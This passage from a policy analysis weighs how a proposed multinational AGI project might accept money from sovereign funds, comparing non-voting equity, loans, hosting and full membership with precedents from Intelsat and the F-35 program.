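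Demand for the shares suggests that investors readily accepted these terms. Lichtenberg also cites data showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A sovereign fund that insisted on real voting power would be asking for more than MGX got.

### What share classes can't prevent

Under Anthropic's structure, a fund can't outvote the founders, but the founders may still want to please it. Amodei worried in 2025 that the company would hope for another investment, which a non-voting shareholder can offer as easily as a voting one.

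A project could weaken that hope by having the fund commit all the money at the start. The fund might promise $2 billion a year for four years, payable whenever the project asks, and could put Treasury bonds in escrow to show that it will pay. The project would then gain nothing by pleasing the fund in year three. But conditions in the contract could preserve the fund's influence. Anthropic can draw another $10 billion from Google only if it meets certain conditions, and Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. If a sovereign fund could refuse to pay because of a "material change" in the project's policies, it would have as much influence as before.

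The company doesn't control chip licenses. A Gulf government can mention its investments when it asks Washington for chips, whatever class of stock it owns. Hosting also depends on separate contracts. The project can refuse to put its weights in the investor's country, but it can't stop another American company from building there.

Contracts can do more to limit what the fund learns. It should receive only the information every shareholder gets, with no board observer, private briefings or early access to models. Listing the company on an American stock exchange helps, because American rules restrict what a public company may tell favored investors.

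### Votes and money in Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organization on which Forethought bases its plan, is an example of states sharing an expensive technology under terms where money buys votes. It began in 1964 with the United States holding 61%. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, each member invested in proportion to its use of the satellites and received votes on the governing board in proportion to its investment, up to 40% of the total. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

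That was fair, and it worked for a telephone network. In an AGI project, the same formula would give a country more votes for buying more compute, which is what the Gulf states want to do.

How much an 8% vote matters depends on the majority a decision needs. If the United States holds 52%, as Forethought proposes, and a simple majority decides, an 8% member can never change the result. Intelsat, however, generally required two thirds of the weighted votes for important decisions. Under that rule, the United States and Forethought's other founders would have 67% together, barely enough. If one founder with 3% disagreed, the others would need a new partner, and the 8% member could demand concessions for its vote. A project that wants to sell voting shares should therefore keep most decisions to a simple majority, although smaller allies will want to require larger majorities.

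### Payment and expulsion in the F-35 program

Foreign partners in the F-35 program paid for a tier of membership, which didn't give them a vote. Britain paid about $2 billion toward development for the top tier. Italy paid $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million for the second, while Turkey and four other countries paid $175 million or less each for the third. In return, partners got a place in the program office, an earlier position in the queue for aircraft, and a chance for their firms to bid for work. The United States kept control of the design and the most sensitive software.

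A paying partner can still lose its place, as Turkey did in the F-35 program. In July 2019 Turkey received Russian S-400 air defense systems, and the United States feared that their radar would help Russia learn to detect the F-35. Within a week, the United States announced Turkey's removal from the program. By then Turkey had paid more than $1 billion, and it never received its jets.

Removing Turkey was expensive because Turkish firms made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million moving the work elsewhere, and it kept buying some Turkish parts for years. Turkey got some protection from making parts and almost none from the money it had put in.

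An AI project should likewise distinguish between members that only contribute money and members that host data centers. A member that has only paid is easy to remove. A host is harder to remove because it has chips, power contracts and perhaps a copy of the weights. The Pentagon could find another factory to make a fuselage part, but an AI project couldn't take back a model that a former member had copied.

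The Gulf funds will have noticed what happened to Turkey and may ask for protection. A project could agree in advance to buy out a removed investor at the price it paid plus interest. For the hypothetical $8 billion stake, with five years of interest at 5%, the buyout would cost about $10 billion. That is a lot of money, but setting the price beforehand makes the threat of removal more believable and shortens any dispute that follows.

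### Five sets of terms

The choices range from no access to full membership. They don't include Japan's trade deal, in which Japan makes large payments but has no say in the investments, because that deal depends on a tariff threat.

| Terms | Provides equity? | Votes | Main influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | No | None | Bargaining with Washington over chips |
| Lending only | No | None | Rights if the project defaults |
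| Non-voting equity | Yes | None | Hope of future money |
| Hosting | Sometimes | None | Control of the site |
| Full membership | Yes | Yes | Votes, information and future money |

**Exclusion** is the easiest option to explain to Congress and leaves no foreign shareholder to monitor. In the $500 billion example, it costs an extra $1.5 billion a year, which is modest for a government that cares about control. But a project that excluded the funds in good years might have to approach them in a slump, when its weaker position would get it worse terms.

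**Taking the money only as a loan** limits what the investor state can gain. A fund that lends $8 billion at 7% earns $560 million a year, even if AGI makes the project far more valuable. CFIUS generally doesn't review ordinary loans until a default could give the lender control. But a loan can't replace missing equity. The lender could also claim the project's chips in a default, so an American trustee should hold that claim and be required to sell the chips only to approved buyers.

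**Non-voting equity** does fill that gap, which makes it the best of the five for a project that really needs Gulf capital. Its weakness is that profits also bring power. If AGI produced $1 trillion a year in profit, an 8% owner would be entitled to $80 billion a year, which could pay for a great many chips and weapons. The project could cap the return, as OpenAI once did when it limited its first investors to 100 times their money. A cap of ten times would still let the fund turn $8 billion into $80 billion, but only once rather than every year.

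The shares should also stay non-voting if the fund sells them to another state. Anthropic's Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. That rule suits a chipmaker selling to the public, but a Gulf fund could use it to transfer votes to a friendly government.

**Hosting** can bring land, power and sometimes a large investment, and it may be quicker than waiting for an American grid connection. But it gives the host physical control, which no shareholder agreement can undo. Hosting makes sense only for serving models that the project could tolerate losing, and the 2026 war is a reason to keep even those sites small.

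The one strong argument for **full membership** is that a member might accept inspections, enforce export controls and give up training rival models in return for a vote, while a shareholder has no reason to do so. That could justify admitting the Gulf states if they were about to build frontier models of their own, but they aren't, because they depend on American chips. Membership would also give unelected rulers a say in how the project uses AGI, and a member that left would keep what it had learned. Singapore has a better claim because it is a close security partner and has already invested billions in these companies. The Gulf states could start as non-voting investors and apply for membership later.

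### Sovereign owners that the project inherits

A project formed by merger would inherit owners such as MGX, so it wouldn't get to choose from that list at the start.

A project could buy out the four sovereign funds, but this would be wasteful. They hold perhaps 4–5% of Anthropic, worth $60–75 billion at the listing price, which is enough to pay for about 1.5 GW of compute. Forcing them to sell at a low price would be cheaper, but it would frighten every other foreign investor and probably lead to years of litigation.

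Changing foreign state investors' rights would cost far less. The merger terms could give them all non-voting shares with the same claim on profits. MGX's votes at Anthropic can't decide anything while the founders agree, so MGX would lose little that a court could value in money. It would presumably also have to give up any special access to information that it negotiated when the companies were private.

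A listed company has another problem, because a fund can buy its shares from other investors without asking the company. CNA reports that GIC will stay invested in Anthropic after the listing, and GIC could buy more shares this way. US law limits foreigners to 25% of an American airline's votes, so many airlines' charters suspend the votes of foreign-held shares above the limit. A project could adopt a similar rule with a limit of zero for foreign states that aren't members.

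The law would help with investors inherited from the member companies mainly if they sought more rights. CFIUS can't review a passive stake just because the company has become important. But a change in an existing investor's rights can trigger a mandatory filing, so a merger that gave MGX a board seat could bring the fund before the committee. MGX might not have to be reported on the FOCI form, because an 8% stake in a company that became half of the merged project would shrink to 4%, below the form's 5% threshold. The project should set its own reporting threshold at 1% and require every state-owned investor above it to disclose its other contracts with the member companies.

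Funds that dislike these terms can sell their shares on the stock market.
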